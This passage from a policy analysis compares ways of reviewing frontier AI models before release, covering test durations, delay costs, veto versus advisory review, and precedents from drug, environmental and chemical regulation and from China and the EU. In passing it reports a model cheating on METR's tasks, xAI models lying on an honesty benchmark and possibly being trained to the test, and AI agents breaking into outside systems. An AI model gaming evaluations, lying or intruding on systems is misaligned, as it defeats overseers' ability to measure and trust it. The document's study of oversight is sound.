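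SB 53 requires large developers to justify any material change to their framework within 30 days, and signers of the European code must send each update to the AI Office. Neither the law nor the code requires a list of what changed. Zhu recommends one, and it would take little work, since Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of new versions of its main safety policy. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53. The changelog for that framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers can't verify the changes it lists.

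### Would companies look less hard for problems?

A company that must publish its test results has a reason not to look for bad ones. It might skip a test that could produce an alarming headline, stop at the first reassuring score, or let lawyers remove detail from the report. A duty to publish could then mean that the company's own engineers learn less, even though the public gets more documents.

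There is good evidence that legal duties affect what companies write. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its compliance framework separately from its existing safety policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

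The evidence about testing itself is thinner. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. The pressure came mainly from the policy's requirement to slow down if a model proved too dangerous, and much less from having to publish the result. His account is a stronger warning about binding review, where a bad result can stop a launch, than about a duty to disclose.

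In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. It then released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time. That model may really have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it to do well on the test. An outside tester could find out by using questions xAI had never seen.

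CDT expects publication to have the opposite effect, because a company will hesitate to skip an important test if it has to admit this publicly. This should work when the law lists the tests a company must report on, but it works much less well under SB 53, which lets each company choose its own tests. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, but a company that never looked for a problem can truthfully write that it found none.

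Nobody seems to have compared how thoroughly companies tested their models before and after they had to publish the results, so the objection is plausible but unproven for testing. Even if it is correct, an outside tester makes it less serious, because the tester decides which questions to ask.

### How much of the credit belongs to review

A duty to publish can reveal only what the company already knows, but that is still quite useful. The critics of GPT-5.3-Codex, the graders of the 12 frameworks and Zhu all worked from published documents, without a reviewer's help. Requiring such documents to have fixed contents and a list of changes would make this work easier and take little extra work to meet.

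Outside testing reveals what the company did not measure, or measured in a flattering way. The clearest gains came from running tests the developer had left out, comparing rival models, and testing versions of a model with the filters off. Only the last requires access that the public can't get. CAISI and FAR.AI made many of their findings after release, and the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra by agreement. None of these cases is evidence that a legal mandate reveals more than voluntary testing does.

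A mandate would still matter when a company refuses access or when findings are needed before a launch. But the public would learn nothing from the review unless the reviewer also had to publish its findings. If the review is secret, only officials and the developer learn the results, and customers may never know it took place.

Officials could measure what review adds by comparing the developer's draft system card for each model with the review and counting the significant findings that appear only in the review. If CAISI published that count six months after each release, with sensitive details removed, Congress would know whether pre-release testing finds anything that a duty to publish alone would miss.

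## How long review takes and what waiting costs

Outside testers can find dangers that a company missed, but a company with a finished model loses money while it waits for them. Most proposals for reviewing frontier models allow about 30 days, whereas outside testers have so far usually had two weeks or less. A 30-day review does not necessarily delay a release by 30 days, because outsiders can test a model while the company is still working on it.

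### How long testers get

President Trump's June order lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. Gottheimer's bill would also allow 30 days, plus one 30-day extension. The European Union's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems.

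Evaluators rarely get that long. The table shows access times that companies and evaluators have disclosed, as collected in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and SecureBio is a biosecurity group.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
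| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

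Many companies do not say how long outsiders had, so these cases may not be typical.

Evaluators can run ready-made tests and find obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In that time, they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed. The evaluation group Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected developing the necessary experiments to take significant time.

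But extra days do not guarantee a clear answer. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day the limited preview began. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, at which the model would fail half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure. It still concluded, partly from results that OpenAI shared, that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. More time would have improved the measurement only if METR had used it to build tasks on which the model couldn't cheat.

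### How quickly new models arrive

Anthropic announced new versions of its most capable model on April 7, June 9, September 1 and November 9, 2026, an average of 72 days apart. A 30-day wait would take up about two-fifths of that interval. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the September release, Claude Fable 5.1, as an upgrade of a model that first went on sale in June. Anthropic's Opus models sometimes came out even closer together. Opus 4.8, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) covered on May 28, came out six weeks after Opus 4.7.

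Not every release would need a full review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on June 30, says the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Sonnet 5 might be exempt under a law that covered only models with new abilities but still need review under one that covered every model above a certain amount of training compute.

Releases also come in clusters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, from November 19, lists recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI had released their strongest models within about two weeks of each other. A reviewer with enough staff for an average month could fall behind in a month like that.

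### When review adds to the calendar

How much a review delays a model's release matters more than how long the review takes. Suppose a company will finish its own tests on March 31. If an outside evaluator starts a 30-day review on March 1, the review adds no delay. If the evaluator starts only when the company has finished, the review adds 30 days.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows that outside review can overlap with a developer's own preparations for release. METR got its first checkpoint, a version of the model saved before release, on July 10, 2025, four weeks before OpenAI released the model on August 7. METR shared preliminary results on August 1. There is no sign that OpenAI would have launched earlier without METR's review.

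Companies also delay models for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back. A government review that ran during such a pause would add little delay. During the 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6, by contrast, most customers had to wait for a model that OpenAI could already supply. But not all of that wait can be attributed to the government, since OpenAI considered some kind of phased release sensible.

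A drawback of overlap is that the model may change during the review. *Expanding External Access* warns that the version evaluators receive could differ too much from the one the company releases. A sensible compromise would be to run most tests on an early version and repeat the important ones on the final version.

Evaluators who already know the company's systems could start sooner. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defenses. Permanently embedded assessors, like those discussed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, could avoid spending the first days of every review getting accounts and learning how the company works.

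### A worked example

This example uses assumed figures. A new model leads its rivals for 90 days, until one overtakes it. It earns the same extra income on each of those days and none afterwards. Review takes 30 days, and that rival's release date does not change.

If review starts only after the company has finished everything else, the company loses 30 of the 90 days, or a third of the extra income. If half the review overlaps with the company's own testing, the company loses 15 days, or a sixth of the extra income.

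Suppose five companies each release four models a year and share one reviewer that can handle ten a year. The reviewer receives 20 models a year, one about every 18 days, but can start a new review only about every 37 days. It reviews models in the order they arrive, and each company must wait for its result.

| | Days of delay | Share of the 90 days lost |
|---|---|---|
| Review comes last, no queue | 30 | One third |
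| Half of review overlaps, no queue | 15 | One sixth |
| Shared reviewer, second model in line | 48 | About half |
| Shared reviewer, fifth model in line | 103 | All |
| Shared reviewer, twentieth model in line | 377 | All |

The fifth model, which arrives less than three months after the scheme begins, waits longer than its time at the front. The last model of the first year waits more than 12 months. Submitting models earlier would not solve the problem, because the reviewer would still receive twice as many as it could finish.

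If a model could ship after 30 days even if its review was unfinished, no company would lose more than a third of its time in the lead, but half the models would ship before their reviews were finished. Exempting half the releases as minor updates would remove the queue if the other ten arrived at even intervals. In practice, the reviewer would also need spare capacity for busy months. If three companies submitted models on the same day, even a reviewer with enough staff for 20 reviews a year would start the third review about five weeks after the first.

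The loss is smaller than in the example if rivals face the same wait, because both models may then keep their 90 days. Users would still get both models late.

### When is waiting worth it?

Waiting pays when the chance that review prevents a harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of the days lost:

*p × H > d × c*

Here *p* is the chance that review prevents the harm, *H* is the cost of the harm, *d* is the number of days review adds, and *c* is the cost of each day.

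Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of *c*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*, the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. Most of that would continue during a review, because customers could keep using older models. Assuming a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, a day's delay would cost about $18 million and 30 days about $550 million.

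A 30-day delay would then be worth its cost only if review had at least a 55% chance of preventing a $1 billion harm, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe. For a $1 trillion epidemic, a chance of about 1 in 1,800 would be enough. The case for making companies wait is therefore much stronger for the worst biological risks than for an ordinary cyberattack.

Review prevents a harm only if the model would have caused it, the evaluator finds the danger, and someone acts on the finding in time. People often overestimate *p* by using only the chance that the model is dangerous. If that chance is 1 in 100 and the other two conditions each have a 1 in 2 chance, *p* is 1 in 400, and a 30-day delay is worth its cost only if the harm would exceed about $220 billion. If half the review overlaps with the company's tests, the break-even falls to $110 billion. Halving the delay lowers the break-even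 as much as doubling the chance that the evaluator finds the danger.

The rule also helps decide when to stop testing. Testers will probably find the most obvious problems in the first week, so each later day is likely to add less. Another day is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent would cost more than the roughly $18 million lost by waiting.

Lost revenue is an imperfect measure of what society loses from a delay. Some customers would switch to a rival, which would hurt the company but have little effect on anyone else. However, users often gain more from a product than they pay for it, and a model that helps doctors or security teams can prevent harm. Any harm it would have prevented during the delay should count as part of the loss.

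Even so, the calculation suggests that understaffing a reviewer costs more than it saves. At $18 million a day, delaying one leading model by a day costs more than CAISI's yearly budget, which is $15 million according to Sexton and $10 million according to other accounts.

### Drug approval: deadlines and money together

Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, accepts that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act, while frontier models ship every few months. But a slow reviewer can become much faster, as the FDA did.

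Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began to pay fees for reviews, and in return the FDA accepted target times for acting on applications. The target is ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one, according to Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group. The median approval time for new drugs fell from 22 months in 1992 to less than 12 in 1999, according to the FDA. Friends of Cancer Research reports a similar fall in the average, from 27 months in 1992 to 13.3 in 2012.

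Lack of staff was one cause of the earlier delays, and the fees helped pay for reviewers. Caution was another cause. Olson (2002) describes the view that the FDA took too long because it didn't want to approve a drug that might later cause a tragedy. AI reviewers would have a similar incentive. People would blame them for clearing a model that helped someone carry out an attack, but hardly anyone would notice the attacks that defenders could have prevented with an earlier release.

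The 1992 law wasn't the only reason drug approvals got faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* shows that average approval times had already fallen from 31.9 months in 1985 to 27.7 in 1990. They dropped below 20 months in the second year of the new system. Since Congress introduced fees and targets together, the figures can't show how well the targets would have worked without the money.

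The drop in approval times also overstates how much sooner patients got new drugs. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* points out that the law set goals for how quickly the FDA acted, not how quickly it approved drugs. The FDA can meet a target by telling a company that its evidence is inadequate, after which the company has to apply again. *Measuring the Pace of New Drug Development in the User Fee ERA* (2000) found that the total time new drugs took to reach the market had hardly changed, despite the faster approvals. An AI reviewer could likewise meet a 30-day deadline while companies spent an extra month preparing for each review. To detect this, officials would have to record when a company first had a model ready, as well as when the review began.

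### Environmental review: a deadline that arrived late

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, including decisions on private projects such as pipelines on federal land. In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline for the most demanding of these studies, the environmental impact statement.

Environmental impact statements have become quicker to complete, but most of the improvement came before the deadline, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The council is the White House office that oversees the process.

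| Year of final statement | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

The median for 2010 to 2018 was 3.2 years. Agencies had begun many of the statements they finished in 2024 before the deadline existed, so a statement that took more than two years did not necessarily miss a deadline. The Council considered it too early to measure the deadline's effect.

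The Council did not try to separate the causes of delay. Work may stop because the applicant changes its plans, an agency is slow, money runs out or the public objects, and agencies have not kept consistent records of these pauses. Lawsuits can also add time, because a court can order more study or stop a project, but the Council's figures leave out any lawsuit filed after the final statement. They also leave out the wait for the agency's decision, which typically lasts another 2.8 months although the rules require only 30 days.

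Review times can vary widely around the median. Of the 1,903 statements finished from 2010 to 2024, agencies completed 118 within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. A company planning a model launch would care about the risk of a long review as much as the median, because its own review could take six months even if the average were 30 days.

About 99% of environmental reviews use one of two shorter processes instead. The simpler one is for types of action that experience shows normally have no significant effect, and agencies can finish it in days or weeks, according to CATF's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026). The other has a one-year limit. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

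AI review could use similar levels. A minor update might need only a few days of standard tests, while a model with a new hacking ability would get the full 30 days. But someone has to choose the level before the tests are complete, and a small change to a model can have effects its developer didn't expect.

### New chemicals: a deadline without enough capacity

The EPA has to review most new chemicals within 90 days. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *New Chemicals Program* (2025) that the EPA met that deadline less than 10% of the time. An undated tracker by the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, shows 416 of 453 chemicals past the deadline and 307 waiting more than a year.

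The most obvious cause is a change in the law. Before 2016, the EPA made a formal judgment on about 20% of new chemicals and let the rest go to market without one. Congress then required a judgment on every new chemical before sale. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* estimates that this increased the agency's workload about fivefold. The equivalent for AI would be replacing a rule that lets developers release a model unless officials object with one that requires approval for every model. The reviewer would receive the same number of models but would have to finish reviewing all of them.

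Incomplete applications add to the wait. On April 1, 2025, the EPA had 427 notices under review, but for 136 of them it was waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order. Between October 2024 and March 2025, almost a third of the risk assessments the agency completed were revisions of earlier ones, sometimes because a company had sent new information. AI developers could cause similar delays by submitting incomplete test results or changing a model during its review.

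The time limit is also easy to extend. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that the law allows up to 180 days for a review, but that the EPA often gets the applicant's permission to take longer. A company that needs the agency's approval has little reason to annoy it by refusing. If an AI law allowed voluntary extensions, its reviews could also often run past the deadline.

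Extra staff can clear overdue reviews quickly, at least in simpler cases. The EPA once assigned a dedicated team to 79 overdue applications for chemicals made in small quantities. The team assessed all of them in two months and reached final decisions on 80%. But the main program completed only 135 cases in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before, and its backlog grew by 19, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

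The 18 decisions on notices filed in fiscal 2025 took less than six months on average, which the firm found promising. But the average covers only notices filed and decided in the same year, so none could have taken longer than a year, and it excludes slower cases that were still pending. Early figures from an AI review scheme would have the same bias, so officials should publish how long unfinished reviews have been waiting as well as how long completed ones took.

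The long waits have rarely ended in a ban. Of 2,267 cases completed between June 2016 and April 2025, the EPA allowed 777 without restrictions and 1,001 with them, while companies withdrew 466. In the other 23, it ordered the chemical kept off the market, at least until the company did more tests, and a court later threw out nine of those orders. The reviews' main effect was therefore to restrict how companies could use a chemical. Some companies may also have withdrawn because they expected a refusal or were tired of waiting.

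### What defenders can do with the time

Ball and Frazier wanted a short wait so that defenders could prepare, which some can do very quickly. After Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 security flaws in Firefox within two weeks. A month's head start would be very valuable to an organization that fast.

Most software defenders can't fix flaws as fast as a powerful model can find them. Anthropic's first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, but less than 1% of the flaws discovered had been fixed by September, according to security researcher Patrick Garrity. There were too few people to confirm and repair them. For a small software project, 30 days with a powerful model might produce a longer list of problems and hardly any repairs. A release delay meant to help defenders should therefore come with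 money and staff for repairs.

OpenAI argues that waiting can waste a chance to improve security. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, the company reported that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Defenders could use it to strengthen their systems before attackers had equally good tools, but that advantage might shrink as models improved. This argument supports giving defenders early access more than releasing the model to everyone at once, since OpenAI's finding concerned one model and the next may be better at attacking.

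According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, many businesses might accept a modest wait in exchange for better security and reliability. Lisa Falzone, president of the security company Athena Security, told TechTarget that a federal review could help a developer win customers' trust. If so, the developer would recover part of the income it lost to the delay. But companies plan launches months ahead, so an unpredictable two-week delay could disrupt them more than a 30-day review scheduled in advance.

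### Competition from developers who don't wait

American officials can't make a Chinese company wait before it publishes a model's weights. Tom's Hardware reports that many industry leaders expect China to eventually catch up with the United States and worry that government intervention will help it do so. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called the increase in intervention "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem". He objected particularly to arbitrary and unexplained export controls, which a review with published rules and a fixed end date could avoid.

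A fixed delay would reduce the American lead only once. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best US models. If every US release were delayed by 30 days, that gap would shrink to about seven months and stay there, as long as American companies kept developing new models at the same speed. They might slow down somewhat, because they would earn less and learn from their users later. But the government and the companies could use the models during the review, so the delay would affect the lead in public products more than the lead in technology.

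Foreign competition also limits how much a long delay can protect people. If a Chinese company publishes an equally dangerous model eight months after the American one is ready, holding the American model back for a year protects people for only those eight months. Defenders could use that time to prepare. After that, the delay would mainly keep a useful tool from the people who followed the rules. In the example with five companies and one overloaded reviewer, the wait would pass eight months during the scheme's first year.

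## What changes when the reviewer can say no

If the reviewer can refuse a release instead of only making a recommendation, the company has more to lose from a bad result and officials have more to answer for. Both may therefore act differently during the review, even if it lasts 30 days under either system. The comparison is easiest to follow if it starts by assuming that they act the same way under both.

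### One hundred models

Suppose companies submit 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. The reviewer flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. On average, that produces 4.5 correct warnings and 9.5 false ones.

A reviewer with a veto stops all 14 flagged models. If the reviewer can only advise, the companies decide whether to release them. Suppose they heed 80% of the correct warnings and 30% of the false ones, because their engineers can often tell when a warning is mistaken. They would then hold back 3.6 dangerous models and 2.85 safe ones.

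The veto therefore stops 0.9 more dangerous models than advice does, and 6.65 more safe ones. It is the better choice if releasing a dangerous model harms society more than about 7.4 times as much as blocking a safe one. The harm from releasing a model that could help start an epidemic easily exceeds that threshold, but the harm from one that writes slightly more convincing scam emails might not.

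The figure of 7.4 depends on how much companies know and whether they act on it. In every row of this table, the veto would stop 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones.

| How companies respond to advice | Correct warnings heeded | False warnings heeded | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | The veto is better if a dangerous release costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always know which warnings are right, and act on it | 100% | 0% | 4.5 | 0 | Never better |
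| They often know, and usually act on it | 80% | 30% | 3.6 | 2.85 | 7.4 times a blocked safe model |
| They often know, but launch anyway | 30% | 10% | 1.35 | 0.95 | 2.7 times |
| They can't tell | 50% | 50% | 2.25 | 4.75 | 2.1 times |

In the last row, advice works like a veto on a random half of the flagged models. If stopping flagged models is worthwhile, stopping all of them is better. The result in the third row is almost the same, although the companies there can still tell good warnings from bad ones. Advice is better than a veto only if companies know more than the reviewer and are willing to lose money by acting on what they know.

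A company often knows more about its model than government testers do, because its engineers have worked with the model for months and can see how the company trained it. But government testers may know more about weapons, where the harm could be greatest. Companies also differ in their willingness to hold back a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but xAI released a coding model that exceeded xAI's own limit on lying.

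A reviewer with a veto can also use what the company knows by hearing appeals. Suppose the company can contest each warning, and the hearing overturns half of the false warnings and 5% of the correct ones. The veto then stops about 4.3 dangerous models and 4.75 safe ones, and its break-even against advice in the second row falls from 7.4 to 2.8. A quick and competent appeal would therefore remove much of the advantage of leaving the decision to the company.

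### What companies tell the reviewer

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is equally accurate with and without a veto. But a company that fears a refusal has a reason to answer only the questions it is asked and to have lawyers check the answers. If this reduced the share of dangerous models the reviewer catches from 90% to 70%, the veto would stop only 3.5 dangerous models, slightly fewer than advice stops in the second row of the table.

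Aviation offers good evidence that people tell more to someone who can't penalize them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own near misses. Many feared that the regulator would use the reports against them, so the following year NASA, which could not punish anyone, took over collecting them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and it has received well over a million reports. However, a pilot who reports a near miss has less at stake than a company with a finished model.

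Voluntary disclosure has limits too. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the European Union's AI Office documents about agents that had broken into outside systems. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A regulator with legal powers can get documents and access that a company would rather not give, but it will find it harder to get an engineer to mention a worrying result that nobody asked about.

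One way to get some of both is to split the jobs, as the British committee's plan for a regulator separate from the UK AISI would do. Companies could still talk fairly freely to the institute, provided the regulator could not demand everything they had told the institute.

### Which mistake officials fear

An official who reviews products can make two mistakes: approving a harmful one, or refusing or delaying a good one. Approving a harmful product attracts far more blame, so many economists conclude that a regulator who wants to keep their job will be more cautious than the public should want.

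Drug regulation is the standard example. Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. President Kennedy gave her a medal. In 1974 the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count.

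In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) used earlier trends to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. The actual number was less than half his estimate. He calculated that patients lost far more from having fewer new drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and compared the net loss to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

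Critics replied that the law was not the only cause. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs relative to research spending also fell in Britain, which had not adopted the same rules. The American decline was steeper, so they still attributed a substantial part of it to regulation.

Another reply is that officials also fear blame for delay when the people waiting are organized. Daniel Carpenter (2002) found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had richer patient groups and more press coverage. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments, and later that month it issued rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening illnesses. AI reviewers would face similar strong pressure, because the companies waiting for a decision are rich and their customers already know what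 the previous model could do.

Caution can also be the right policy. It is difficult to withdraw a product once people depend on it, whereas an official who waits can learn more and approve it later. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to calculate how cautious the FDA should be. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will appear to work. When the researchers weighed the harm of each kind of mistake, the best figure was 24 to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By their measure, the 2.5% rule was much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. A single standard for all the dangers of AI could have the same fault.

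The evidence on faster drug review is mixed. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained at least 140,000 years of life from the speedup under the 1992 user-fee law and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn for safety. That suggests the FDA had been too slow. But Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings or be withdrawn. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding holds, a deadline can make an overly cautious regulator rush its decisions.

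All these studies concern how strict or fast a binding reviewer should be, and none compares a veto with advice. The FDA also has trial results from patients, which reviewers of AI models lack. Still, the example shows how much a reviewer's caution could matter. Suppose officials who fear blame flag 95% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Their veto stops 0.25 more dangerous models than before and 19 more safe ones, or 76 more safe models for each extra dangerous one.

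An adviser may also warn too often, because issuing a warning has little downside for the adviser. With the same error rates, only one warning in seven would be correct, compared with about one in three in the original example. Companies would then have good reason to ignore the adviser's warnings.

### Blame after a disaster

If a company releases a model against official advice and someone dies, the company will get most of the blame. If the government approved the model, the company can point to the approval. Whether the approval helps the company in court depends on the law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a heart catheter protected its maker from most state-law claims about the design. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug warning label the FDA had approved.

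A law that followed the first case would make a veto more attractive to companies and weaken their reason to look for dangers the reviewer had missed. Under a law that followed the second, companies would have to wait for approval and could still be sued, but they would remain careful after approval. Congress would need to choose explicitly, because the Court based the two decisions on differences between the device and drug statutes.

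### What courts can examine

US courts generally review only an agency's final actions, meaning decisions with legal consequences. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court would not review official recommendations on which military bases to close, because the president could reject them. A company that lost customers over an unfair advisory report might therefore have no final action to challenge. A refusal to allow a model's release would be much easier to challenge, and the agency would have to give reasons. Judges would ask whether those reasons were rational, but would usually defer to the agency on technical questions.

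A court is less likely to correct a mistaken approval, since anyone who sues must show that the decision has injured them or soon will. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by doctors to the FDA's looser rules for an abortion pill because the doctors had not shown this. People worried about a future catastrophe from an AI model would have the same difficulty. Lawsuits would therefore push a binding reviewer toward approval, which might offset some of the caution that comes from fear of blame.

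### Staff

An adviser can pick the few models that seem most worrying, but a licensing body has to decide every case the law covers. Its decisions must also hold up on appeal, so it needs lawyers as well as testers.

A refusal rarely ends a review. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketched how a duty to share test results could grow into a system in which regulators authorize releases. A regulator unconvinced by the results could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model. Each of these requests would create more work for the reviewer as well as the developer.

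Few governments seem ready for this. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed.

### Advice that binds and vetoes that lapse

Advice can have the force of an order if ignoring it can lead to serious penalties. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), ranchers sued over a wildlife agency's opinion that the operation of a federal irrigation project threatened two species of fish. The opinion was legally only advice to the agency that ran the project. But that agency risked penalties for harming the fish if it disregarded the opinion, so the Supreme Court found that the opinion had a "powerful coercive effect" and let the ranchers challenge it.

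Governments have similar influence over AI companies. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after only a request, two weeks after export controls had taken Anthropic's best models off the market. Belfield suggests that governments could also apply pressure by letting only companies that accept oversight buy large numbers of advanced chips. A company that needed chips for its next model would then be reluctant to ignore advice about the current one.

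A veto can lapse if the reviewer doesn't use it in time. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must notify the FDA, and may begin the trial if the agency doesn't stop it within 30 days. Gottheimer's bill would apply a similar rule to AI models, with a 60-day deadline. Critics have objected to the deadline in OpenAI's advisory scheme for the same reason. If the reviewer in the example finished only half its reviews in time, its veto would stop 2.25 dangerous models, fewer than the 3.6 that advice would stop if it always arrived on time.

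### China: clearance before a public launch

Rules in force in China since August 2023 require providers to assess and register generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) explains. The main procedure is called *bei'an*, which means filing something for the record, but in practice companies wait for officials to accept the filing before they launch.

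The process has four main steps:

1. The company tests its service against official security requirements, or pays someone else to do so.
2. It submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can test the service itself.
3. The national regulator decides, and publishes the names of the services it has accepted.
4. The company displays the model's name and filing number to users.

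An app that merely connects to a model already on file needs only a simpler local registration.

Most of the tests concern what the service says. The official *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), the basis for a national standard that took effect in 2025, listed 31 risks, including challenges to "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of others' rights. Testers asked the service at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of a set of permissible ones. The document mentioned malware and weapons only in passing and set no tests for them.

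The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had visited an AI company's office to question its model. The company failed the first time and was not clearly told why. It asked its competitors what to change and passed after a months-long process.

China's regulator accepted about two generative AI services a day between the end of June and October 31, 2026. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives a total of 988 at the start of that period. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) gives 1,245 at the end, plus 955 apps registered locally. These figures count services, and one company or model may account for several. The announcement doesn't include refusals or waiting times, so outsiders can't work out how many services the review has stopped or how long it has delayed the rest.

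China's system shows that a binding review can handle a large number of products when the tests are standardized and fairly simple, but it is weak evidence that a government could test for hacking or biological weapons as quickly. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover purely internal use.

Companies seem to have concentrated on what the review measures. In 2026 Chinese police inspected AI models and services that were already registered. More than 60% of the companies had problems with how they obtained, labeled or used training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. More than 200 services did not have the required cybersecurity protections. The police found that most operators had devoted their security resources to preventing inappropriate answers and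 lacked verifiable controls over how data moved through their systems. The police did not say how they chose the companies, so the percentage may not apply to the whole industry.

### The European Union: restriction without a license

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer does not need approval to release a model, but it must tell the European Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers: the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, and ask for changes.

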